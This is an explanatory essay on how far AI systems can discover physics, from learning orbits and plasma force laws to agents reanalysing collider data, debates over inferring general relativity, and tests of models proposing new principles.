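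Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give the second, more convincing reply in *From Kepler to Newton*. They blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network was given. Given 100 positions, it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). Given just two, which are enough to determine the next position under Newton's law, it represented the force almost perfectly (0.999).

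A transformer can learn Newton's force, but the version given 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force. People who already knew the answer chose the setting that produced the force and knew to look for it inside the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network never produces an equation, and that an automatic physicist would need some way to extract one without being told what to look for.

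### Unexpected forces in a dusty plasma

The best example of AI finding something new in measurements is a study of dusty plasma at Emory University. A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, and a dusty plasma also contains small solid particles, as in Saturn's rings. The particles pick up negative charge and repel one another, but ions streaming past leave a positively charged wake beneath each particle, which can attract a particle lower down. Two particles at different heights therefore don't push on each other equally, and physicists had no exact formula for these forces.

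For *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023 preprint, published in PNAS in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues filmed plastic particles about a hundredth of a millimetre wide floating in an argon plasma. They ran five experiments with 9 to 18 particles and tracked each particle in three dimensions, 200 times a second. The 15-particle experiment lasted only 49 seconds.

They assumed that each particle's horizontal motion follows Newton's second law:

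acceleration = pushes from the other particles + push from the surroundings − drag × velocity

Each push is a force divided by the particle's mass. A separate neural network learned each term on the right, and the researchers trained all three together until the sum matched the measured accelerations. On data kept out of training, R² was between 0.991 and 0.996. Ilya Nemenman, one of the researchers, says they can describe the forces with more than 99% accuracy (Emory University, 2025). But the R² figure covers only the sum of the three terms, and three wrong terms could add up to a right total. To check for this, the researchers calculated each particle's mass in two ways, from the drag and from the forces between particles, and the results agreed.

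The results contradicted two common assumptions. The first, from the simplest theory, is that a particle's charge is proportional to its diameter, and so to its mass to the power 1/3. The measured power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. At 0.80, a particle four times as heavy as another carries about three times the charge, while the theory predicts 1.6 times.

The other assumption was that the screening length, roughly the distance over which the plasma hides a particle's charge, depends only on the plasma. It turned out to be larger for larger particles, varying by almost a factor of three. Earlier experiments had already reported an increase, so this result was less surprising.

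To check whether their method itself could have produced these results, the researchers also simulated particles that obeyed the standard assumptions, and the method correctly recovered the masses and charges. They still can't explain the charge result. Collisions in the gas are the obvious explanation, but those should push the power below 1/3, and most of the measured values are above it. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) reports that the paper won one of the six prizes PNAS awards each year.

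People did much of this work. They assumed Newton's second law, pairwise forces and a drag proportional to velocity, and they got the charges and screening lengths by fitting a textbook formula to the network's output. The network could find the pattern only because people had also made the right measurements, in an experiment they designed so that a network could learn from it. With fewer than about nine particles, the system tended to settle into a rotating crystal, in which the distances between particles hardly change. A magnet under the plasma kept the particles moving, and the researchers deliberately mixed particles of different sizes.

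### Agents that analyse old collider data

Particle physics has large archives of data that anyone can download, but turning them into a measurement takes months or years of programming. An analyst has to select the relevant collisions, estimate how many of those selected come from other processes, correct for what the detector missed, and work out the uncertainties. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney et al., March 2026) showed that agents could do all of this and draft the paper. The work used data from the CMS detector at the LHC and from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors at LEP, the earlier collider in the same tunnel.

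In the June version of the work, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One agent coordinated others that wrote the code, checked the plots and criticized the physics. Each analysis took roughly 10 hours and began with a short prompt that gave the goal and the location of the data. These are some of the results, beside the published values:

| Quantity | Agents | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force (GeV) | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 |
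| Width of the Z boson, which reflects how fast it decays (GeV) | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 2.984 ± 0.008 |
| Share of Z decays to quarks that produce bottom quarks | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 |
| Higgs decays to tau particles, relative to the predicted rate | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 1.01 ± 0.41 |

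Moreno and colleagues compared nine values with the published ones, and eight agreed within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low because the agents had not fully corrected for collisions lost at some energies. The agents' uncertainties were about 3 to 22 times as large as the published ones, which made agreement easier to reach. Some of the extra uncertainty comes from the public data, which are often only part of the original sample and lack some calibrations. The researchers present no numbers from DELPHI, where the agents ran on an older model.

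Experts still chose the quantities and wrote instructions on how a collaboration conducts an analysis and which methods and software to use. For ALEPH, the agents could also search hundreds of the experiment's earlier papers, and a physicist had prepared the data. A person had to approve the analysis, based on a 10% sample, before the agents could look at the full result.

One mistake shows why people also have to check the work afterwards. The first full Higgs result was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agents then noticed that they had used an arbitrary estimate for one background instead of their own measurement of it. Correcting this changed the result to 1.20, much closer to the expected value of 1. The correction was reasonable, but the agents made it after seeing the result. ATLAS guarded against this in 2012 by freezing its selection rules in advance.

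The agents produced one measurement that nobody had published for collisions between electrons and positrons, the Lund jet plane. When a Z boson decays into quarks, each quark produces a spray of particles by splitting again and again, and the Lund plane maps these splittings by angle and momentum. The agents found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 main splittings per spray, somewhat more than in the simulations they used for comparison. Their first draft claimed that the data ruled out those simulations, until an automated reviewer found that they had mishandled the uncertainties. Moreno and colleagues call the measurement a candidate that others should verify. People chose the quantity and the method, and told the agents in the prompt that this would be the first such measurement. Accepted theory already describes the process measured, and none of the analyses found a new particle or law.

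Other groups keep people more closely involved. In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) had agents measure the shape of ALEPH collisions and wrote no analysis code by hand, but a physicist approved each important step. The team inspected the plots, noticed an excess of particles in one direction and traced it to a region of the detector.

In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to measure how often collisions produce the J/ψ, a particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark. In proton collisions, the ratio of their values to the published ones averaged 1.000 over 39 measurements, but individual ratios typically differed from that by about 20%, so the average overstates how accurate the measurements are. In collisions between lead nuclei, the six ratios averaged 1.158. The public lead data contain only glancing collisions,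 and anyone who missed that restriction could have mistakenly compared them with a published result for head-on collisions.

Physicists still outperform AI agents in direct comparisons, though not by much. In *Collider-Bench* (2026), six agents tried to reproduce parts of four LHC analyses from public information, and none reliably matched a physicist working with AI. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (August 2026), a doctoral thesis on ATLAS data, judged that AI systems were still worse than a competent researcher at extracting physics from data, but that the gap was "not very wide".

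Checking an analysis may be harder to automate than doing it. Lean could verify each step of the Yang–Mills proof, but *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that physics analyses have no comparable tool. An analysis can run without errors and still give a plausible but wrong number. Physicists could spot the problem in the Z boson analysis by looking up the published width. They have no published value to compare with the Lund plane result, so somebody will have to repeat that analysis independently.

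## What existing data cannot settle

Agents can now reanalyse old collider data in hours, so it matters how much is left to find in those data. A more intelligent system would presumably learn more from the same measurements than people have. The best-known argument about how far this could go concerns a falling apple.

### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story with a moral by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. It imagines an Earth where the average person is far cleverer than on ours. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture of about 4.2 million bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) More pictures follow, ten years apart. By studying each one for a decade, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

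Yudkowsky argued that people use evidence very wastefully. He claimed that an ideal reasoner with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that mass curves space and time, replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Yudkowsky did not say that the reasoner would believe the theory, and he allowed that Newton's mechanics might still rank higher.

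He also accepted that there are limits. On average, one more bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity reveals nothing about it. He argued that human science is nowhere near these limits.

Mercury moves in an ellipse that slowly turns, and in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it turns faster than Newton's theory allows. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1882 Simon Newcomb, with better calculations and more data, got 42.95, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. General relativity gives 42.98. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) got 42.8 from observations that Le Verrier himself had used, so his figure was more than a tenth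 too low even though his data could have brought him close to the right answer.

Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* measures the evidence needed to single out a hypothesis in bits. Singling out one hypothesis among 100 million takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that a wrong hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing would leave about a hundred wrong ones. Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein could not have found the right equations without already having a great deal of evidence. One reader objected that most theorists wrongly believe they are right, so Einstein may simply have been lucky.

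Einstein's work on general relativity supports a weaker version of the claim. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* said that Einstein reasoned for years without making a mistake that only further experimental evidence could correct. A reader pointed out that Einstein spent 1913 to 1915 on the wrong equations and abandoned them partly because they gave the wrong figure for the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021) reports that the final theory gives 12/5 of the earlier figure, so the wrong equations gave about 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43. Einstein did need a measurement to correct him, but astronomers had made it decades earlier and any physicist could have used it.

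### Why the apple is not enough

In a long reply published in 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravitation highly probable, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity a serious contender. He argued that both claims are wrong.

Suppose the camera films two apples falling side by side. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but on film the apples drop at the same rate and don't move together. To a reasoner who has never heard of the Earth, that looks like evidence against Newton. The attraction exists but is far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart:

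force = G × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

acceleration = force / 0.1 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²

distance moved in 10 seconds = ½ × acceleration × 10² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres

That is 1.3 nanometres, or about 13 hydrogen atoms in a row. titotal's post uses an acceleration ten times too small and so gets a distance of only one atom. It also gives Mercury's excess as 38 arcseconds, Le Verrier's old figure, instead of 43. Neither error changes the conclusion that a webcam could not detect the attraction. Apples dropped from half a metre fall for only a third of a second, during which each would move towards the other by about a hundredth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple more than seven billion times as hard as the other apple's gravity pulls on it.

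Filming more apples would not solve the problem, because the air flowing around two apples might push them together slightly. To measure the attraction between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment. He used balls of about 160 kg, 1,600 times as heavy as these apples, and a delicate balance in an enclosure that kept out draughts.

The frames also fit many other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an enormous mass far outside the picture. titotal then revealed that his two sample images, an apple and some grass, were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's gravity.

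Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a picture of a falling apple contains much more than the fall. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple bend it. Apples can exist only if atoms hold together, and somebody must have built the camera, so the laws of physics must permit chemistry and intelligent life. The most promising route to general relativity is probably to work out the laws of electromagnetism from light, get from them to special relativity, and then look for a theory of gravity that fits, since Newton's does not. The equations of general relativity are also short, at least for someone who already knows the geometry.

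An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could have general relativity on its list of hypotheses after seeing three video frames of a falling apple, and perhaps before seeing the first. But an ordinary camera records only three colour values at each point, too few to reconstruct the light's spectrum, and the reasoner would have to infer the properties of the camera, the lamp and the apple along with the laws of physics. General relativity would remain a hypothesis that the frames could not confirm.

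### When two theories predict the same data

A standard formula from probability theory shows why. For two rival theories A and B,

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if A is true, divided by their probability if B is true. If A made the data ten times as probable as B did, the odds shift towards A by a factor of ten. If both theories made the data equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Intelligence does not enter into the formula at this point. A brilliant reasoner and a mediocre one who both calculate correctly will get the same ratio.

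For an apple falling near the ground, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by roughly one part in a billion. The reasoner also has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same video frames, and that estimate absorbs the difference. The likelihood ratio between the theories is therefore 1, so any preference the reasoner has for one of them must come from its starting odds. Intelligence can improve those odds, for example by showing that one theory conflicts with electromagnetism, but if they are still badly wrong, watching the apple will not correct them.

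Astronomers faced this kind of underdetermination twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain it. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope near the calculated position and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Others proposed changing the law of gravity. The discrepancy of 38 or 43 arcseconds per century could not settle the question, because astronomers could give Vulcan whatever mass and orbit would produce it. If anything, the discovery of Neptune made Vulcan seem the more likely explanation.

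New observations and a new theory together settled the matter. Photographs from three solar eclipses, in 1901, 1905 and 1908, showed no sign of Vulcan. General relativity then gave 43 arcseconds with no adjustable parameters, which counts in its favour. Suppose, for illustration, that an unseen planet could have produced any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100 with equal probability. Observing 43 would have a probability of 1 in 100 if Vulcan existed and close to 1 if general relativity were true. The likelihood ratio would be about 100 in Einstein's favour, based on a measurement made before he had the theory.

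Existing data can decide between theories, even ones proposed after the data were collected, if the theories predict different results for those data. Otherwise someone has to find a measurement for which the predictions differ, and make it. General relativity predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. In 1919 astronomers went to Brazil and the island of Príncipe to test this by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse.

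In Yudkowsky's own story, a planet full of geniuses works for years after the first picture and still cannot choose between two models of the aliens' universe. The first 128 bits of the second picture rule out one of them.

### Cause and effect

Even very large amounts of data can leave two theories tied when they come from watching and not from intervening. Suppose an archive contains 100 readings of the current through a piece of material and of its temperature:

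| | Warm | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| High current | 40 | 10 |
| Low current | 10 | 40 |

The current and the temperature are clearly correlated. One theory is that the current heats the material, as currents generally do. On this theory, the current is high half the time and the material is warm in 80% of those cases, so 40 readings in 100 show a high current and a warm material. The other theory is that warmth raises the current, since some materials, such as semiconductors, conduct better when warm. On this theory, the material is warm half the time and the current is high in 80% of those cases, which also gives 40. The two theories also give the same counts in the other three boxes, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 with a billion readings in the same proportions.

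A person with a lamp could settle it in a few minutes by warming the material, keeping the voltage fixed, and seeing whether the current rises. If it doesn't, the second theory is wrong. The archive contains no reading like this, where the temperature changes for a reason unrelated to the current.

Passive data can sometimes settle causal questions. Precisely timed readings can show which quantity changed first, and a cause should change before its effect. With three or more quantities, the pattern of correlations can rule out some causal arrangements. Some quantities also vary naturally. Jupiter's moons, for example, orbit Jupiter rather than the Sun, which gave astronomers the comparison between central masses that Kepler's planetary data lacked.

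### The value of choosing where to measure

If new measurements are needed, their number depends heavily on who chooses them. Suppose a detector starts to respond at some voltage between 0 and 1,024 millivolts, and a physicist wants to find this threshold to within one millivolt. Each test applies one voltage and shows whether the detector responds.

The best method is to keep testing the middle of the remaining range. The detector stays silent at 512, so the threshold is higher. It responds at 768, so the threshold is lower. It then stays silent at 640 and responds at 704, so after four tests the threshold lies between those two values, in one sixteenth of the original range. Six more tests narrow it to one millivolt, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. Each test yields one bit, the most that Yudkowsky's limit allows on average.

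Now suppose the voltages are chosen at random. After n tests, the average gap between the highest voltage that triggers no response and the lowest one that does is 2 / (n + 2) of the range. Ten random tests therefore leave an average gap of a sixth of the range, and it takes 2,046 to reduce it to 1/1,024 of the range. Evenly spaced tests do better but still need 1,023. Random tests become more wasteful as the gap shrinks, because more of them land outside it and only confirm what the physicist already knows. Once the gap is a hundredth of the range, this happens to 99 tests out of 100.

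In real experiments, noise means repeating each test, so either method needs more tests. An archive is usually more like the random tests, since the people who made it had other questions in mind. A large archive can still be good enough, because someone with 2,000 suitable readings doesn't need to choose ten new ones.

The saving comes from choosing each voltage after seeing the previous result, so the AI system doesn't have to run the tests itself. It could send a voltage to a technician, wait for the result and send the next one, and the technician would still finish after ten tests. If the AI had to choose all ten voltages in advance, it could do no better than space them evenly, which would locate the threshold only to within an eleventh of the range. The saving also disappears if the AI chooses badly.

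An AI without a laboratory therefore loses little information, as long as people run the tests it asks for and report each result before the next test. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse couldn't move the Sun or the stars either. They could only choose where and when to point a camera.

### Where old data may still hold something new

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used particle physics as his example of a field where more intelligence may not help much. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that particle physicists have developed many theories but "lack the data to choose between them". He doubted that superintelligence would help them do drastically better, except perhaps by letting them build a bigger accelerator sooner.

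He is largely right about theories that involve very heavy particles. As a rough rule, a new particle too heavy for a collider to produce still changes what happens there, by a fraction of about

(g × E / M)²

where E is the energy of the collision, M is the particle's mass and g is the strength with which it interacts. For E = 1,000 GeV, M = 10,000 GeV and g = 1, the change is 1%. At M = 100,000 GeV it is 0.01%, and an experiment accurate to 1% has no chance of seeing it. Even when the change is large enough to see, a particle with g = 2 and M = 20,000 GeV also produces 1%. The two theories agree at every energy well below the masses involved, because the data depend only on g divided by M. Telling them apart takes collisions energetic enough to produce one of the particles. No calculation can take the place of those collisions, since physicists make predictions in order to compare them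 with experimental results, as 4gravitons' *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* (2024) explains.

Amodei's example is a weaker guide to the rest of physics, and even to the rest of particle physics, because the likelihood ratio is often unknown rather than equal to 1. Comparing two theories with old data requires working out what each predicts for those data, and the calculations can be very hard. MIT Physics' *Machine learning and theory* describes theorists using machine learning to speed up such calculations and to eliminate untenable theories. This work can make it possible to test theories against old data without any new measurement. The agents that measured the Lund jet plane in old ALEPH data did something similar on the data side, by extracting a quantity that nobody had published.

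Old data are also likely to contain discoveries that the people who collected them had no reason to look for. After Galle found Neptune, astronomers learned that earlier observers had recorded it many times without recognizing it as a planet. Finding it in those records required knowing which faint dot to check. In a similar example from biology, Amodei notes that researchers had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. An AI that has read the literature and doesn't tire should be good at finding such connections, although turning CRISPR into a tool still took laboratory work.

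Old data are much less promising when the relevant factor never varied, lay outside the instrument's range, or was never recorded. The LHC's triggers discard most collisions within moments, and no later analysis can recover them. The original muon-only design of the search for neutral currents would have lost them in the same way. Biology has a similar problem. Amodei says it always lacks clear data that isolate one effect from thousands of others or that come from intervening in a process. He expects AI to help there mainly by designing and directing experiments, and he calls it a misconception to think of AI only as a tool for analysing data.

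Ten well-chosen measurements could in principle be enough to decide among a thousand rival theories, since each could rule out half of those remaining. In particle physics, however, one of the ten may need a collider that does not exist. The discovery of the Higgs boson came 28 years after the first workshops on the Large Hadron Collider.

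## Proposing new theories and principles

An AI system that derives consequences or fits data takes the concepts in its equations as given, but the most famous discoveries in physics changed the concepts. People debating whether AI could make such a discovery usually cite general relativity. Einstein started from two principles and then looked for measurements to support them.

### Einstein's starting point

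*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's names for three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as in the proof of the gluon formula. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases, as in symbolic regression. Abduction proposes an explanation for a puzzling fact. Deduction and induction mostly work with existing concepts, while abduction can introduce new ones.

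The fact that puzzled Einstein was that all bodies fall at the same rate. Newton's theory uses two kinds of mass. Inertial mass measures how hard a body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore has

acceleration = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g

where g is the strength of gravity at that place. Bodies fall together only if the ratio is the same for all of them. Newton confirmed this with pendulums to one part in 1,000, and Loránd Eötvös later reached one part in a billion. But Newton's theory gives no reason for it. Electricity has no such rule, since two bodies of equal mass but different charge accelerate differently in the same field.

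In 1907, Einstein found an explanation for why bodies of different masses fall together. In a closed lift accelerating upwards at a constant rate through empty space, a physicist releases an iron ball and a wooden one together from the same height. Nothing pulls on either ball, so the floor reaches both at the same moment, whatever their masses. To her, this looks exactly like falling on Earth. Einstein proposed that no experiment in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. If this equivalence principle is true, bodies must also fall together under gravity.

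From there he could use deduction. Suppose the lift is 3 metres wide and accelerates at 9.8 m/s². A ray of light takes 10 nanoseconds to cross it, and in that time the floor rises by

½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

which is less than a third of the width of a proton. The ray hits the far wall lower by that amount. If the principle is right, light must also bend in a lift standing on Earth. Nobody could have measured so small an effect, but the Sun's gravity is strong enough to produce one that astronomers could photograph in 1919.

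Einstein's other principle, general covariance, was that the laws of physics should have the same form for all observers, including accelerating ones. It took him until November 1915 to find equations that satisfied both principles and reduced to Newton's law when gravity is weak. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly correct equations by early 1913, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law.

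Measurement did play some part. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was an experimental result, and Mercury's orbit later counted against the wrong equations. But Mercury's orbit was almost the only known disagreement with Newton's theory, so, as Zahavy points out, a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to reduce. The clue was the equality of the two masses, which Newton's theory predicted correctly but did not explain.

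### What AI has produced so far

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three categories:

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | Transistors | Predicted protein structures, weather forecasts |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | A formula for the concentration of dark matter, the gluon formula |
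| C | A principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None |

Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are loose. The gluon formula arguably belongs in A, since it solves equations that physicists already had. The Higgs mechanism is in B, yet they also list it among the great leaps that neither induction nor deduction can account for. In their view, AI lacks the way of working in which a physicist picks a principle, derives its consequences and then tries to refute them.

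They also argue that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. Ancient astronomers predicted the sky from patterns alone. For example, 235 lunar months last almost exactly as long as 19 years, so the Moon's phases return to the same dates every 19 years. An astronomer can use this pattern without knowing about gravity. Laws such as Kepler's came later, and principles later still. AI programs began by extracting equations from data, as Eureqa did. The most prominent recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without producing an equation.

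Shalyt and colleagues say that this reflects what people have chosen to build, not a law of AI. The argument is also weaker for language models, because the gluon formula and the Yang–Mills proof are explicit mathematics that people can check, not predictions without understanding.

The lack of examples in category C is also weak evidence that AI can't produce new frameworks. If physicists produced one new framework every ten years on average, at random times, about 90% of years would pass without one. Language models have been contributing research-level derivations for less than a year, so we would expect no new frameworks from them yet, even if they were as good at this as all the world's physicists together.

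### Why new ideas are cheap

Shalyt and colleagues do not think having new ideas is the hard part, since "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space". For example, a standard catalogue of the simplest additions to the Standard Model lists 59 possible terms, even for a single family of particles. Including or omitting each one gives 2⁵⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, possible theories that a computer could generate automatically.

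The hard part is judging which ideas are worth developing. That depends on how difficult an idea is to develop, whether it is likely to be useful, and whether it makes predictions that an experiment could refute. Some physicists are very good at this but rarely write down how they do it, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts would find plausible, but a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first, and somebody has to keep working on it anyway, as Einstein did for about a decade.

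As a remedy, they propose a sandbox for theories, in which a model would adopt temporary axioms, use algebra software to work out what follows, and revise the axioms when they lead to a contradiction. Lean, by contrast, can check that a conclusion follows from its axioms but cannot determine that the axioms need replacing. Part of the software needed for the sandbox already exists, in programs that can start from a theory that works at low energies and search for more fundamental theories that would produce it.

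### Whether a language model can choose axioms

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, takes a harder line and calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap to new axioms. He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, and that it could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light. By testing which assumptions to drop, it might also have caught the error that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years.

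That last task takes more than a search through the stated requirements. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein imposed on his theory, which can be combined in only 127 ways. But the mistake was an assumption about what unchanging gravitational fields look like, and it wasn't on the list. A search would have missed it unless the system had also written down the assumptions everyone took for granted.

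According to Zahavy, Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining how it would physically feel to be in a lift, which a system trained only on text cannot do. Zahavy suggests giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act, for instance by cutting the lift's cable.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that bodily imagination cannot be essential. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts, and he got there through mathematics. They are right about that, but wrong that he had no data to work from. Planck had precise measurements of the light from hot objects and had already found a formula that fitted them. He introduced the fixed amounts to explain why the formula worked.

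Balani and Panda also report an objection based on Richard Feynman's later route to general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Nobody could have done this in 1911, because quantum field theory did not exist. Still, it shows that the same theory can be reached from several starting points, and some may suit a machine better than Einstein's.

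A simulated world would probably help less than Zahavy hopes, since it contains only the laws its programmers put in. One built on Newton's laws would show the iron ball and the wooden ball landing together in the accelerating lift, but a few lines of algebra show that too. Einstein's bold step was to extend the principle to light and everything else, and a Newtonian simulation could not have tested whether that was true.

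Many physicists have expected computers to propose new theories eventually. Lifeboat Foundation's *Will artificial intelligence ever discover new laws of physics?* describes a 1980 lecture in which Stephen Hawking suggested that the end might be in sight for theoretical physicists, though perhaps not for theoretical physics. In Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything*, the physicist Max Tegmark hopes to discover "all kinds of new laws of physics" with AI. His program had already recovered 100 known formulas from a textbook.

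Shalyt and colleagues, who include physicists, see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity. They cite an OpenAI model that in 2026 disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a combination of techniques from two fields. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who tested a network on simulated planets, calls this real conceptual progress but notes that it drew on ideas already in the literature.

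### Models that stop at a historical date

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he says that a system that passed would count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all mental tasks.

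The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had the equivalence principle in 1907 and published it in a review article soon afterwards, so the training data would include it. The model would still have to find the right geometry and equations, which is extremely hard, but Zahavy thinks current AI could plausibly do this part. To test whether AI can invent the principle, the training data would have to end before 1907.

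In 2026, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried an earlier cutoff date. He trained his language model, Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 22 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of text from before 1900. He then gave it observations that led to relativity and quantum theory, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also described the lift thought experiment to it. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. But it mostly failed, and Hla reports that it tended to imitate the wording of old texts without connecting the phenomena.

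This result is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. Dolma, a public collection of training text, has three trillion tokens, about 136 times as many as Hla's model was trained on. A model as small as his would probably also fail at problems that a good physics student could solve in 1899, so it was unlikely to invent new physics. The hints in Hla's prompts also included the lift, so even a success would not have shown that the model could think of it.

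*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports the same limit on a smaller scale, in a model with 110 million parameters trained on texts in which the Sun goes round the Earth. The model occasionally produced fragments close to the idea that the Earth moves, but it could not keep an explanation going for several sentences. The paper suggests that the model's size was probably the main reason.

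A larger historical model needs more old text, but the supply is limited, and each added document could let in later knowledge. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model that was supposed to know nothing after 1930, but it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks in a model with a 1913 cutoff by asking it about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about anything after 1913 suggests a leak. This method catches leaked events more easily than leaked ideas, but leaked ideas are what would spoil a test on relativity.

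Disguising the physics is an alternative, but it doesn't always work. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a language model with 20 billion parameters was asked which of two theories reinterpreted the facts, as Einstein's did compared with Lorentz's earlier theory. It was right 87% of the time when it could see the names and 48% when the researchers replaced them, which is no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% both times because the formula contains the expression 1/√(1 − v²), which identifies the theory even when the names are replaced.

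### Three invented worlds

Invented physics avoids this problem because no textbook contains the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described three invented worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block stops the moment you stop pushing. In another, based on Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its nature. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

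The models saw 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and never the rule itself. They had to work out a set of rules, restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, predict what would happen in five new situations, and finally look for mistakes in their own work. Each stage was a fresh session that received only the text of earlier answers. Two language models judged the results, and a person settled their disagreements. Each model tried each world five times, giving 15 attempts per world:

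| Attempts that passed, out of 15 | F = mv | Aristotle | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the rules | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Restating them precisely | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Predicting new situations | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Organizing the rules well | 11 | 15 | not scored |
| Everything | 6 | 6 | 0 |

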